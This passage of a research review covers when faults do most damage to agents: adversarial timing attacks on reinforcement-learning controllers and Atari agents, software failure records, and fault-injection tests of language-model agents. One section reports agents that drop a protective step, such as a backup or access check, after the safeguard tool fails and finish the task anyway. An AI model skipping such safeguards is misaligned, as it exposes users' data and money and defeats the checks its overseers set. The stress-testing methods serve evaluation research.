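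The learned adversary jammed from the first tick of every episode against the standard controllers on the pendulum and the cart. On the drone, its median start was one tick later, and it split the jamming into an average of 1.79 blocks.

This is weaker evidence for early faults than it seems, because the reward penalises waiting. When the controller is working, V usually falls, so the adversary loses a point each time it holds back. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that this term encourages continuous jamming near balance. They also show an episode against the self-timed controller on the cart in which the adversary let the pole drift for about 0.24 seconds, then jammed until the crash at 0.56 seconds. The greedy adversary jammed from the start and needed 0.64 seconds, so waiting halved the jamming time.

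### Why unstable machines favour an immediate attack

An inverted pendulum falls without constant correction, so blocking its controller does damage at almost any time. Delaying the attack also gives the controller time to bring the pendulum closer to balance, which lowers its V. In the bound from Haroon and colleagues, each jammed tick multiplies V by at most 1.22², so each halving of V before the attack adds about 1.7 ticks to the minimum number of jammed ticks needed for a crash.

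A long tool-use task usually isn't unstable in this way. If the fare lookup fails at step 2 of the booking task, the flight and the customer's money are unaffected, and the agent can try again. A false fare returned without an error is more like a falling pendulum, because later choices can build on it and make it harder to correct. But its effect doesn't grow steadily, and it may do little harm until the agent pays at step 19.

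The driving task is probably a better comparison. The car can recover from many errors on a straight road but not from the same errors at a corner. In the booking task, payment and other actions that the agent can't undo are like corners. An adversary that can inject only one fault should then wait for such a step, or inject the fault earlier if its effect will last until the agent reaches that step.

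### What the attacks show about training

In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) tested how the frequency of attacks affects learning. They continued training agents that had almost finished learning Breakout or Pong, altering each observation with a fixed probability.

The agents' scores fell and then recovered at attack probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, but did not recover during the experiment at 0.8 and 1.0. The recovered agents played almost as well as the originals when there was no attack, and better than the originals when every frame was attacked.

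Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery begins once the agent's stored experience contains enough attacked frames. This could explain the delay, but not why more frequent attacks prevented recovery. Even constant attacks don't always prevent it. Kos and Song retrained a Pong agent with a disturbance on every frame, and it regained a good score and withstood disturbances larger and smaller than those in its training. Kos and Song used a different learning algorithm, so the two results don't establish a general limit on how often to attack.

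Robustness to one kind of attack may not carry over to another. He et al. tested Pong agents that had trained against attacks. On a scale from −21 to 21, these agents scored between 17.9 and 21.0 without an attack, between 15.1 and 20.1 under the preference rule, and between −12.1 and −8.0 under the advantage-based attack.

None of these single-agent experiments compared training against timed attacks with training against the same number of randomly timed attacks. Behzadan and Munir varied the frequency of attacks but not which moments they hit. Sun et al. and Haroon et al. attacked fixed agents and left defender training to future work.

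In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) train teams of cooperating agents against timed attacks in the strategy game StarCraft II. Their adversary first forces one agent to take a harmful action. Over the next few steps, it injects recovery-time faults by attacking the teammates whose action values changed most in response, such as those moving in to heal or protect the first agent.

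The adversary uses a planning network to choose when to begin its attacks. For each of the next 20 steps, the network estimates how much the whole sequence of attacks would lower the team's expected reward if it started at that step. The adversary is more likely to begin at steps with a larger estimated loss, but at a high temperature setting the choice is almost random.

Lee and colleagues report that teams trained this way were significantly more robust than teams trained with existing methods. That result can't be credited to timing alone, because their adversary also chooses its targets differently. They also compare their planner with random step selection, which is the right control for isolating timing. They cite Yuan and colleagues as evidence that attacking at the steps where attacks most reduce reward helps agents learn to be robust.

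### What separates these agents from language-model agents

Timed attacks are easier to design when an agent has few possible actions. Pong offers six, and Kos and Song found that these have only three distinct effects: move up, move down or do nothing. An adversary can compare the consequences of all three, but it can't compare the consequences of everything a language model might write.

The adversary in these experiments also has unusually precise control. Sun and colleagues used a method that can reliably alter an image so that the agent takes the action they want. A tester who injects a false fare of €240 has less control over what the agent does next. The fare makes an expensive hotel look affordable, but the agent may still choose a cheap one or check the fare again, so the fault might do no damage even at the right step.

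Adversaries in these experiments can also practice at little expense. A simulated robot's step represents about 4 milliseconds, and Sun and colleagues trained each robot antagonist for 8 million frames. Haroon and colleagues trained 84 adversaries per machine, each for up to 25,000 episodes. By contrast, even a few hundred runs of a coding agent can be expensive for a tester.

The rewards are also *dense*, meaning they arrive at almost every step. The racing car's reward depends on its current speed and position, and the jamming adversary receives a new value of V after each decision. The booking agent, however, may get only one result, when the task succeeds or fails at step 20. If an adversary injected two faults during that run, the result alone wouldn't show which one mattered.

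Atari agents and language-model agents also differ in memory, which matters when comparing early and late faults. The Atari agents that Lin and colleagues attacked saw only the last four images, so a false image disappeared from their input after four steps, though the ball might still be in the wrong place because of it. A language-model agent can reread a false fare from step 2 at step 18.

*ARB4WM* (2026) is a benchmark for reinforcement-learning agents that use a learned model of their environment and update an internal memory as they act. One of its tests alters every nth frame to find how rarely an adversary can attack and still destabilise the agent. A large effect from rare attacks would suggest that the memory amplifies them. Because the attacks come at regular intervals, the test does not measure whether an early fault does more damage than a late one.

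## Records of software failures, and what they suggest about faults during recovery

Lee and colleagues trained StarCraft II teams against an adversary that attacked the agents coming to help its first victim. Ordinary software usually has no such adversary, but its recovery can still go wrong, and engineers have kept detailed records of these failures.

### Faulty error handlers

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues examined 198 failures in five distributed systems, which store or process data on many machines, or *nodes*. They chose the failures at random from severe ones that users had reported, studied the logs, code and fix for each, and reproduced 73. They classed 48 of the 198 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or lost their data.

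Engineers had designed these systems to survive the loss of a node. In 44 of the 48 catastrophic failures (92%), the initial problem was not fatal and the software raised an explicit error, but the *error handler*, the code meant to deal with that error, did so incorrectly. Incorrect error handling contributed to only 25% of the other failures.

| What was wrong | Share of catastrophic failures |
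|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| The handler shut down the whole system for too broad a class of errors | 8% |
| The handler contained an unfinished "TODO" or "FIXME" note | 2% |
| The handler had a system-specific mistake that any test running that code would expose | 23% |
| The handler had a more complex mistake | 34% |
| Something other than error handling | 8% |

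The trivial mistakes, in the first three rows, together account for 35%. In one case, HBase, a distributed database, was splitting a section of a table that had grown too large. It deleted the record of the old section, and then the split failed. The error handler only logged the failure, so the data was lost. The developers fixed the bug by making the handler retry.

Yuan and colleagues wrote Aspirator, a program that searches Java code for the three trivial mistakes. In nine systems it found 121 bugs and 379 bad practices, and raised 115 false alarms. Developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the 171 problems the researchers reported.

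### Ordinary events can matter as much as faults

Of all 198 failures, 77% required more than one input event, and 90% required no more than three. The order of events mattered in 88% of the failures that required multiple events.

Most of the events behind these figures were normal operations, so the figures are not evidence about multiple faults. Starting a service was necessary for 58% of the failures, writing data for 32%, and an unreachable node for 24%. In one failure of the file system HDFS, the three events were uploading a file, adding to it and starting another node.

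Yuan and colleagues found that 74% of the failures were certain to happen once the right events occurred in the right order, regardless of their exact timing. This is a reason to schedule faults based on the state of the run rather than at a fixed step.

About 38% of the failures occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time, but a tester doesn't always have to wait that long. For example, HBase normally splits a table only when it grows past a certain size, but a test can start the split directly.

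### A faulty handler is different from a second fault

The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out the many errors that handlers dealt with correctly, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. The 92% is therefore the share of catastrophes that involved bad error handling, and doesn't measure how often an error leads to a catastrophe.

The study also doesn't show that a second fault occurred during recovery. Yuan and colleagues attribute these catastrophes to more than one fault, but the additional fault is usually a handler bug that existed before the first error. A tester can expose such a bug with a single error if that error reaches the right handler. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend starting from each handler and working backwards to a test that runs it. They doubt that random fault injection would find many of these bugs, because some handlers run only after a rare sequence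 of events.

A few of their cases do involve trouble during recovery. In HDFS, a client with corrupted memory read a block of data and wrongly treated the stored copy as damaged. It tried the other two copies with the same result, and the system marked the block as unrecoverable. Every attempt to recover failed because the fault was still in the client's memory.

In another case, HBase lost contact with a server and began to restore that server's data from its log. The server came back during the recovery, started a new log and accepted new writes. HBase restored only the old log, so the new writes were lost. The server's return caused this failure, though it would have been harmless on its own.

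### Retries that fail

Stoica, Sethi and colleagues studied 70 retry bugs in eight open-source applications (*If At First You Don’t Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, 2024). In 36% of them, the software made the wrong decision about whether to retry, for example by repeating a request it had no permission to make. In 33%, it retried without a pause or without a proper limit on the number of attempts. In the remaining 31%, it carried out the retry incorrectly.

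One of the incorrect retries occurred when HBase was emptying a table. If the first attempt failed after creating only some of the new files, the retry failed without a second fault, because it tried to create files that already existed. A booking agent could have the same problem if a half-completed reservation held the last room and its retry found the hotel full.

Stoica and colleagues also built a tool, Wasabi, that injects faults where software retries. It runs each selected test once with a single fault and once with up to 100 faults in a row. The retry can succeed after a single fault, so the first run checks whether the software then continues correctly. The second checks whether the software pauses between attempts and eventually stops retrying.

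Of the 42 real bugs these tests found, 5 were in how the software carried out the retry and 37 were missing pauses or limits. Wasabi can detect a missing pause only by comparing two consecutive faults, and it looks for a missing limit by making retries fail repeatedly. It therefore found the 37 bugs only because the fault also hit the retry. This is fairly direct support for injecting faults during recovery, although the proportion partly reflects what Wasabi checks for. A missing pause is easy to see in a log, whereas corrupted data may go unnoticed.

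Repeated faults can also hide later problems. If an operation gives up after several failures at its first retry point, the test never reaches the second retry point. Wasabi therefore targets one retry point per test. In the booking task, an agent whose fare lookup always failed would not get far enough to show how it handles a failed payment.

Research on crashes offers less direct evidence. *An Empirical Study on Crash Recovery Bugs in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2018) analysed bugs in how systems recover from node crashes. *Coverage Guided Fault Injection for Cloud Systems* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) adds that crashes or reboots at particular moments can trigger these bugs. But one crash may be enough to expose a bug in recovery code, so these bugs don't show how often a second crash is to blame.

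### When the response keeps the outage going

In a *metastable failure*, a system's response to a fault keeps the system overloaded after the fault has ended. Suppose a payment service can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. A brief fault creates such a long queue that every reply arrives after the sender has timed out. If each sender retries three times, every payment produces four requests and the service receives 320 a second. It keeps answering requests that have already expired, and the queue keeps growing.

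*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) covers 22 such failures at 11 organisations, 21 of them from public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of the publicly reported ones. Engineers often had to reduce the load to end the outage, and one incident at IBM lasted over three days.

About 45% of the incidents had more than one trigger, such as a surge in traffic and a software bug. This figure includes incidents in which the triggers acted together from the start, so the second trigger did not necessarily strike during recovery. Bronson and colleagues, whom Brooker (2021) quotes, regard the feedback loop as the root cause, since many triggers can start the same loop. On this view, a tester should pay as much attention to what the response to a fault does as to when the fault arrives.

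Metastable failures are severe, but *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, a paper by employees of a large cloud company, describes them as rare. It says resilience mechanisms prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in the public cloud.

### Agents improvise their error handling

A language-model agent has no prewritten code for handling most of the errors it encounters. When the fare lookup times out, the model takes the error message as input and generates its next action the same way it generates any other. This changes how a tester should use the evidence from software failures.

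A broken handler often does the same wrong thing every time, so one test can reveal it. An agent might retry the lookup in one run and invent a fare in the next, so the tester needs repeated runs to estimate how often each happens. The agent's response to a fault also isn't written in code that a tool like Aspirator could search. Because that response can depend on everything in the agent's context, the step at which a fault occurs could matter more for agents than for conventional software, though the failure records aren't enough to confirm this.

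The comparison is closer for the *harness*, the conventional software that connects a model to its tools and controls its run. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a coding agent's harness. In one experiment, the model added code to rescue runs that stopped too early, but this code returned output that the harness could not accept. The resulting error appeared in 13 of 50 validation runs, and in 40 of 110 training runs in the next round. The added code is a faulty handler of the kind Yuan and colleagues found, and a tester can look for it in the same way.

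Harnesses also need tests for crashes. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, proposes five points at which to kill a running process. One is when an external action may have taken effect but the system has not yet recorded the result. A crash then leaves it uncertain whether the action took effect, as with a timed-out payment.

### One fault or two in a recorded run

*VERSE* also includes a large fault-injection experiment. Wang and colleagues took 297 recorded runs in which a coding agent had solved its task, and used a recording only if it succeeded again when replayed without a fault. They then changed a step in the recording and executed the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment. After the last command, the agent could continue on its own, and the task's tests determined whether it had succeeded.

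| Injection | Runs that then failed |
|---|---|
| Any single fault (3,868 injections of 15 kinds) | 35.7% |
| Single faults in tool calls, logic or edits | 44–50% |
| Single faults in the context | 6.7% |
| Duplicating a retry loop | 99.2% |
| Shortening the context | 0.4% |
| Two faults together (780 injections of three pairs) | 81.0% |

Two faults together did more damage than either alone, but one didn't necessarily make the other worse. Two unrelated faults that each ruin half of runs will together ruin 75% of them, and two that each ruin about 56% will together ruin 81%. The overall rate of 35.7% is a poor baseline because it includes many faults that rarely cause failure. The paired injections also used only three combinations of faults.

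The two faults were also in the same altered recording, so neither depended on how the agent responded to the other. Suppose the recording of a booking run contains a timeout at step 2 and a wrong price at step 3. The recorded commands continue regardless, and the agent cannot respond until the recording ends. Testing faults during recovery requires a live agent that has begun to deal with the first fault when the second arrives.

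The 99.2% figure for duplicated retry loops needs similar caution. The researchers added those retries to the recording, so it doesn't measure how often a live agent fails when its own retry goes wrong.

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair 298 failed runs. Changing one step turned 50.3% of them into successes, and allowing up to five changes raised this to 67.1%. Single faults are therefore a reasonable model for many of these failures, even if paired faults do more damage.

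### Agents that recover by dropping a safeguard

An agent can complete its task after a fault and still do harm. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that required a protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it, scanning a document before uploading it or checking access before querying a database. They made the protective tool fail, then inspected the actual files, uploads and queries to see whether the agent had gone ahead without protection. The equivalent in the booking task would be an agent that pays even though the fraud check timed out.

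Across seven models and 12 tasks, agents dropped the protection after a fault in 41 of 249 runs when the fault targeted the protective tool, and in 9 of 247 runs when faults were random. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed the task. A test that measured only task success would have counted those 39 runs as good recoveries, and training that rewarded only completion would reinforce dropping the protection.

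The comparison between targeted and random faults doesn't isolate the effect of location, because the two kinds reached the agents at different rates. Agents also lost protection in 33.5% of runs without any injected fault. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped protection in response to a fault, but in 25 of its 36 targeted runs it worked without protection from the start.

Clearer error messages did not reliably help. In a second experiment with four models, agents dropped protection in 43 of 143 runs when the tool reported an explicit failure, and in 48 of 142 when it reported an unknown result. In 68 runs, they continued to plan unprotected operations even after a verification tool correctly reported that protection was missing.

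The second experiment also came close to injecting a fault into the retry itself. Ma and colleagues set the number of times the protective tool could fail at one, two or three, so an agent that tried again could meet another failure. For two of the models, the number of runs in which the agent dropped protection was:

| Maximum failures | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen Plus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 36 | 13 of 36 |
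| 2 | 16 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| 3 | 20 of 36 | 11 of 36 |

Repeated failures made DeepSeek V4 Pro much more likely to continue without protection, but had no such effect on Qwen Plus. In all 11 Qwen Plus runs in the last row, the agent dropped protection after the first failure. The later faults could not have influenced that decision, so a tester should report how many runs reached the second fault.

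This experiment changes the number of faults as well as their timing. DeepSeek V4 Pro may have dropped protection because the failures interrupted its recovery, or because there were more of them. To separate these explanations, a tester could give every run two timeouts, with the second at about the same step in each run. In half the runs, the second timeout would interrupt the agent's retry after the first. In the other half, the first timeout would come several steps earlier, so that the agent had already recovered from it.

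## Records of failed agent runs: where the decisive error falls and how long it stays hidden

Agents also go wrong without an injected fault. In 2026, several research groups read failed runs to find the step where each went wrong. Their records show where errors occur naturally and how many steps pass before a sign of trouble appears.

### How annotators choose the step

Most of these studies look for the *decisive error*. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) uses a definition from earlier work, in which a step is decisive if replacing it, while keeping everything before it unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. Annotators mark the earliest such step.

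Taken literally, this definition would often make the first step of a run the decisive one. Suppose the booking agent pays for a flight on the wrong date at step 19. A reminder at step 1 to check the date might have prevented this, so step 1 would be decisive even though the agent did nothing wrong there. In practice, annotators also require the step to be a mistake. Wang, Xie and Huo add in their guideline that a wrong idea counts only once the agent has settled on it.

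The dataset contains 102 runs of coding agents, selected from an initial 500. The largest cut, from 364 to 102, removed runs that failed more than one test, because such runs may contain several separate errors. The remaining failures are therefore unusually easy to trace to one step. Two developers labelled each run independently, and their agreement on the step had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

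They then checked 30 of the labels by correcting the marked step and letting the agent continue, and all 30 runs succeeded. This is better evidence than a label alone, but they did not also restart the agent from the same points without a correction, so some runs might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Shen and colleagues measured success before and after labelled steps and found no drop at about two thirds of them, although language models had chosen those labels.

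### Error, lock-in and first visible sign

Zhao and colleagues, who described the agent that built a website in the wrong folder, studied 1,794 runs on 89 command-line tasks. The runs came from seven language models, each in three harnesses, and 1,184 of them failed. A language model drafted the labels, then two people checked them against the whole run and decided the final labels.

Each failed run was annotated with the decisive error, the first visible sign of trouble, and *lock-in*, the point after which the agent made no successful recovery.

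| Event | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
| First visible sign | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

Zhao and colleagues measured the gap within each failed run and found that agents had a median of only one step to repair an error. Subtracting the medians suggests a longer gap of about five steps. The gaps varied widely. In 39.1% of failed runs, the error left no step for recovery, but in 239 runs it left more than ten.

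The delay of roughly ten steps between the error and its first visible sign is also a difference between medians, so it may not be the typical delay within a run. It excludes failures that never showed a visible sign. Lock-in is also a judgement. It means that the agent did not recover in that run, though recovery may still have been possible.

Only 8.8% of the decisive errors came from an obstacle in the environment. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was an unchecked assumption by the agent. In one run, the agent tried to create a shared folder using `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. The command returned a "not found" error, which meant only that `sudo` was unavailable. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually set up the folder in the wrong place. Its final check of the access rules showed no problem. A tester could reproduce this with a signalled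 fault at step 1, but a test that checked only for a later crash or error message would miss the misplaced folder.

Of the successful runs, 71% also contained at least one error that the agent recovered from. Recoveries took a median of five steps. Agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones. This comparison exaggerates the difference in agents' behavior, because Zhao and colleagues counted only responses before lock-in. A successful run never locks in, so its agent has the whole run to respond.

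### Errors that begin before the labelled step

Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to find the *origin* of each failure, the earliest step at which the system's state went wrong in a way that led to the failure. The origin came while an agent was carrying out an operation in 34 runs, and while it was planning or choosing an action in 24. In 71 of the 95 runs, the first thing to go wrong was the agents' knowledge of the task, such as a plan or a noted fact.

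Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failures in which people had already labelled the decisive step. The origin matched the human label in 40 runs, came earlier in 37 and later in 11. When it came earlier, the median difference was three steps. Usually a plan or list of facts already contained a wrong assumption, and an agent acted on it at the labelled step. When the origin came later, the agents had usually repaired the labelled error, and a different one caused the failure.

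The two sets of labels were within one step of each other in 66% of the shorter runs (median nine steps) and 45% of the longer ones (median 33 steps). In the shorter runs, random guesses would be that close about a third of the time. The researchers checked the 11 later origins by hand but report no human agreement figures for their annotations, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the annotator's mistakes.

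An error can also go unnoticed even when the evidence against it is plain. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the failure appeared, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of those 68. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it. The number of steps before a contradiction appears is therefore only a lower bound on how long an error stays unnoticed.

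### Tasks in which the error comes late

The decisive error can also come later in a run. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) collected 486 failed runs, 400 from customer-service tasks and 86 from coding tasks. Three people labelled each run, and the decisive error often fell in the middle or later part. Qi and colleagues explain that agents in these tasks first gather information from the user or the code, then make the important decisions. The booking task is similar, since the agent spends most of the run comparing options and pays only at step 19.

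The labelling rule may also have caused some errors to be recorded later than they occurred. Annotators looked for the earliest mistake they could support with evidence, and a poor plan at step 2 may not contradict anything in the run yet.

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 2,790 runs in which agents searched for information to answer difficult questions. They divided each run into *spans*, stretches of work towards one immediate goal, and marked every span containing a mistake that affected the answer. In failed runs, the first marked span was most often near the start or end. A median would hide this pattern, because it could fall in the middle of the run, where first errors were less common.

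Error rates also varied with the kind of work. Searching took up much of the runs but had a relatively low error rate, while making decisions and finalising the answer had much higher rates. A tester who wants realistic faults in a research agent should therefore choose them by what the agent is doing as well as by step number. But these first errors are not necessarily decisive, because 36.9% of the successful runs also contained an error, and the annotators did not have to show that correcting the first error would have saved a failed run.

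### Why automatic labels come too late

Reading long runs is slow, so researchers are building programs to find the decisive error automatically. Wang, Xie and Huo built one that uses a language model to inspect the failed test and the parts of the run that seem relevant. It found the exact step labelled as the decisive error in 52% of their 102 runs, which averaged about 52 steps each. When it was wrong, it chose a later step 81% of the time, and the average delay was 14.5 steps.

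Early errors were the hardest to find. Depending on the language model, the program found 19% to 26% of the errors that occurred in the first fifth of a run, compared with 54% to 57% of those near the middle. If the first plan is wrong, everything after it follows from the same mistake, so no step marks a change from good work to bad. The program then tends to pick the step where the consequences become obvious.

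Some of this lateness is unavoidable. If the error is at step 3 of 50, 47 of the 49 possible wrong guesses are too late. Even so, a tester who used such labels to decide where to inject faults would often reproduce the symptom instead of the original error.

Detecting a failure during the run is harder still. Zhao and colleagues gave a language model only the beginning of each run and asked whether the agent had already passed lock-in. Its positive answers were correct 82% of the time. But even when given the task's main requirements, it detected only 28.8% of the cases that had locked in, and its median warning time was zero steps. Human annotators could see how each run ended, so an error that looks obvious in their labels may have been hard to recognise when the agent made it.

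### Delays outside benchmarks

A benchmark run ends after a limited number of steps, which limits how long an error can stay hidden in it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 automated tests, but a person reading the output caught about 70% of the failures.

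In one case, a logging bug saved an error page in a data store that a language model later used. The model treated the error as news and wrote an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at a technology company. In another, a component could not find a file and stopped filtering its data for five days. It logged the problem, but nobody read the entry.

These delays span many separate runs, so they are not directly comparable with the ten steps in the command-line study. The fault may enter in one job and cause damage in another. To check for this, a tester would have to inject a fault in one run and keep watching the runs that reuse its output.

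The range also can't show how often failures go unnoticed, because Wu included only failures that had gone unnoticed for a time. Failures that nobody has found yet are missing, and these may have the longest delays. Wu also classified the failures with the AI model that helped build the system, without independent annotators.

### From natural errors to injected faults

These records can help a tester choose realistic faults. For a command-line agent, a silent fault in the first few steps that gives the agent a false belief about its surroundings is a good candidate. The test should follow the agent for well over ten steps after the fault, because many errors stay hidden for that long. For a customer-service agent, a wrong value just before an important decision may be more realistic.

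However, an error in a common position isn't necessarily more likely to cause failure. Like the records of software failures, a collection of failed agent runs doesn't show how often an error leads to failure. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 60 contain an early error and agents repair half of these, leaving 30 failures. Another 20 contain a late error and agents repair only two, leaving 18 failures. Most failures then begin early, although a late error causes failure 90% of the time and an early one only 50%.

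Qi and colleagues counted every error in a sample of 50 failed runs and found 331 besides the decisive ones. The agents later repaired 205 of these, or 62%. A fairer estimate of the danger at each step would therefore also count the errors repaired at that step, in both successful and failed runs.

Marking the earliest decisive error also makes early steps look riskier than they are. If every run had 27 steps and the agent had a 4% chance of making a fatal error at each one, about two thirds of runs would fail, as in the command-line study. The median fatal error would come at step 10, before the middle of the run, even though every step carries the same risk. The observed median of 7 is therefore only weak evidence that early steps are riskier, especially since real runs vary in length.

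Records of natural errors also contain few errors from steps that agents nearly always get right, such as the payment in the booking task, although a fault there can do great damage. Measuring that damage still requires comparing runs with and without the fault.

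## Controlled experiments: the same fault placed early or late in a language-model agent's run

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared runs with and without a fault on the same scientific problems. For some kinds of fault, it also moved the fault to an earlier or later point. This is fairly direct evidence on timing, although several other things changed along with the fault's position.

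### SciARP

The SciARP benchmark contains 620 problems in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics. A language model wrote a full solution to each problem and split it into 3 to 13 turns that build on one another. In a 12-turn chemistry task, for example, the agent works out the product of one reaction and uses it as the starting material for the next. A turn is larger than a step because the agent may call several tools within it.

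A second model inserted the faults, which change the information that the agent receives. Human reviewers and a language model checked every task and every fault. There are 13 types of fault in four families:

| What the fault affects | Types of fault | Average loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the problem | Changed terminology, changed units, changed symbols, missing condition | 9.4 |
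| Evidence | False premise, wrong citation, corrupted data, conflicting sources | 21.7 |
| Reasoning | Contradiction of an earlier step, correlation treated as causation, misleading method | 50.7 |
| Conclusion | Pressure to sound certain, appeal to authority | 31.5 |

In the main tests, eight models each attempted the clean and faulty versions as separate live runs, three times per condition. Every faulty run contained one fault. A run counted as accurate only if the final answer was right and the solution was scientifically valid. Human annotators and Claude Opus 5, which was also one of the tested models, judged the runs independently, and a criterion counted as met only if both agreed that it was.

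Some changes should do no harm to a careful agent. In one published example, the task gives the mass of an electron in grams instead of kilograms. The agent uses the number without converting it, so the momentum it calculates is a thousand times too large. Two turns later it correctly converts the resulting wavelength from metres to picometres, but doesn't notice the earlier mistake.

### Early, middle and late faults

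Lyu and colleagues could move only seven of the 13 types. The other six, which include every evidence fault and every conclusion fault, depend on particular points in a task. The next table averages the loss of accuracy over the eight models, in percentage points:

| Fault | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed terminology | 3.4 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Changed units | 3.7 | 6.4 | 10.9 |
| Changed symbols | 5.6 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
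| Missing condition | 22.4 | 18.2 | 24.5 |
| Contradiction of an earlier step | 44.4 | 53.0 | 51.9 |
| Correlation treated as causation | 41.3 | 85.9 | 77.4 |
| Misleading method | 30.6 | 36.7 | 37.3 |

On average, all seven did more damage late than early, and the same was true in 44 of the 56 combinations of model and fault type. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a late fault leaves less opportunity to check and correct the work, as the repair model also predicts.

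Losses rose from early to middle and again from middle to late for only three fault types: changed terminology, changed units and misleading methods. Missing conditions did less damage in the middle than at either end, while correlation faults did more. Comparing only early and late faults would hide both patterns. The published averages have no margins of error, so the smaller differences, such as the one for changed symbols, may be due to chance.

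Much of the increase for misleading methods comes from Gemini 3.7 Flash, which lost 43.0 points after an early fault and 75.2 after a late one. Without it, the average loss rises only from 28.8 points for early faults to 31.9 for late ones, and faults in the middle cause the largest average loss, 34.4 points. Claude Opus 5 lost less after a late fault (16.0 points) than after an early one (23.5).

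Position had the largest effect for the correlation faults, but this may not mean that late faults misled the agents more. Lyu and colleagues also scored each turn from the fault onwards for whether the reasoning was valid and whether the agent completed the turn's task. The average loss in valid reasoning was about 25 points for early faults and 20 for late ones, while the loss in completed turns was 31 points for early faults and 67 for late ones.

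An agent would produce this pattern if it rejected the unsupported causal claim and then did not deliver the result requested in that turn. Claude Sonnet 5's results in the main tests fit this explanation. Under correlation faults, its accuracy fell by 64 points and its turn completion by 62, but the validity of its reasoning fell by only half a point.

### Three problems with the comparison

The labels "early" and "late" describe a fault's place among the turns where that type of fault could go, not its place in the whole task. If quantities with units appear only at turns 8, 9 and 10 of a 12-turn task, a changed unit at turn 8 counts as early. Kraishan's midpoint had the opposite problem, since it often fell near the start of the run. In both experiments, the label does not reliably indicate how much work the agent has done or how many steps it has left.

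The mix of tasks can also matter as much as the fault's position. In a separate experiment, Lyu and colleagues varied the number of faults from one to three, which requires tasks with room for more than one. A single misleading method caused a loss of 44.8 points in that experiment and 34.0 in the main one. A single correlation fault caused losses of 87.7 and 66.7 points, respectively. The different mix of tasks is the likely reason. For misleading methods, the 10.8-point difference between the experiments is larger than the 6.7-point difference between early and late faults. If some tasks allow a fault only at a late turn, those tasks may account for part of a timing effect.

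The scores for individual turns are also hard to compare between early and late faults, because they average over all turns from the fault to the end. In a 12-turn task, a fault that spoils exactly one turn lowers the score by 9% if it enters at turn 2, when the average covers 11 turns, and by 50% if it enters at turn 11, when the average covers two. Lyu and colleagues report that reasoning scores, like accuracy, fell further after late changes of terminology and units than after early ones, but the reasoning scores would show this pattern to some extent even if every fault spoiled the same number of turns. Final accuracy doesn't have this problem.

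### Latent faults

The position experiment leaves out the faults that take longest to cause a failure. Lyu and colleagues defined the onset of a failure as the first turn at which the faulty run was worse than its clean partner in its information, reasoning or progress. Of the failures caused by wrong citations, 74% began at least two turns after the fault, as did 58% of those caused by corrupted data. Most failures from changed terminology (94%) and correlation faults (84%) began immediately.

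A false value does harm when the agent uses it, which may be well after it arrives. One example in SciARP compares genetic variants in 19 records from patients and 6 from parents. The fault changes the label of one parent record from "missense", a variant that alters a protein, to "synonymous", one that doesn't. The run then goes as follows:

1. At turns 1 and 2, the agent counts the records in each group. It gets 19 and 6, as it should, because the counts don't depend on the label.
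2. At turn 3, it checks the labels and accepts the false one.
3. At turn 5, it calculates that 1 of the 6 parent records is missense, when the true number is 2.
4. At turn 6, it reports a difference of 6.14 percentage points between the groups instead of 22.81.

The onset delay in this example comes from the structure of the task. If the tester had corrupted the label just before turn 3, the agent would have made the same mistake at the same turn. Injecting the fault at turn 1 instead makes a difference only if the agent checks or uses the label before turn 3. For a silent fault like this, the turn when the agent first uses the false value may therefore predict the damage better than the turn when the tester injects it.

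The same reasoning applies to the fare at step 2 of the booking task. If the agent first uses the fare at step 8, to set the hotel budget, a fault anywhere between steps 2 and 7 leads to the same wrong budget, unless something prompts the agent to look up the fare again. The error can then spread, because the agent chooses a hotel to fit the budget and plans airport transfers to fit the hotel. Correcting the fare later does not correct the hotel or the transfers.

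This may be why the effects often lasted. Of the effects that spread beyond the turn where they began, 82.9% were still present at the final turn. The contamination model predicts this result, although the agent may only have been reasoning correctly from a false value. An effect that begins one turn before the end also has almost no time to disappear, so a long onset delay makes persistence more likely even if the agent is equally good at repair throughout.

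Agents usually kept running after these faults. Corrupted data reduced accuracy by 34 to 53 points, depending on the model, but reduced the share of completed turns by less than 4 points. A tester who watched only for agents that stalled or reported an error would have missed nearly all of this damage.

### When damage does not follow depth

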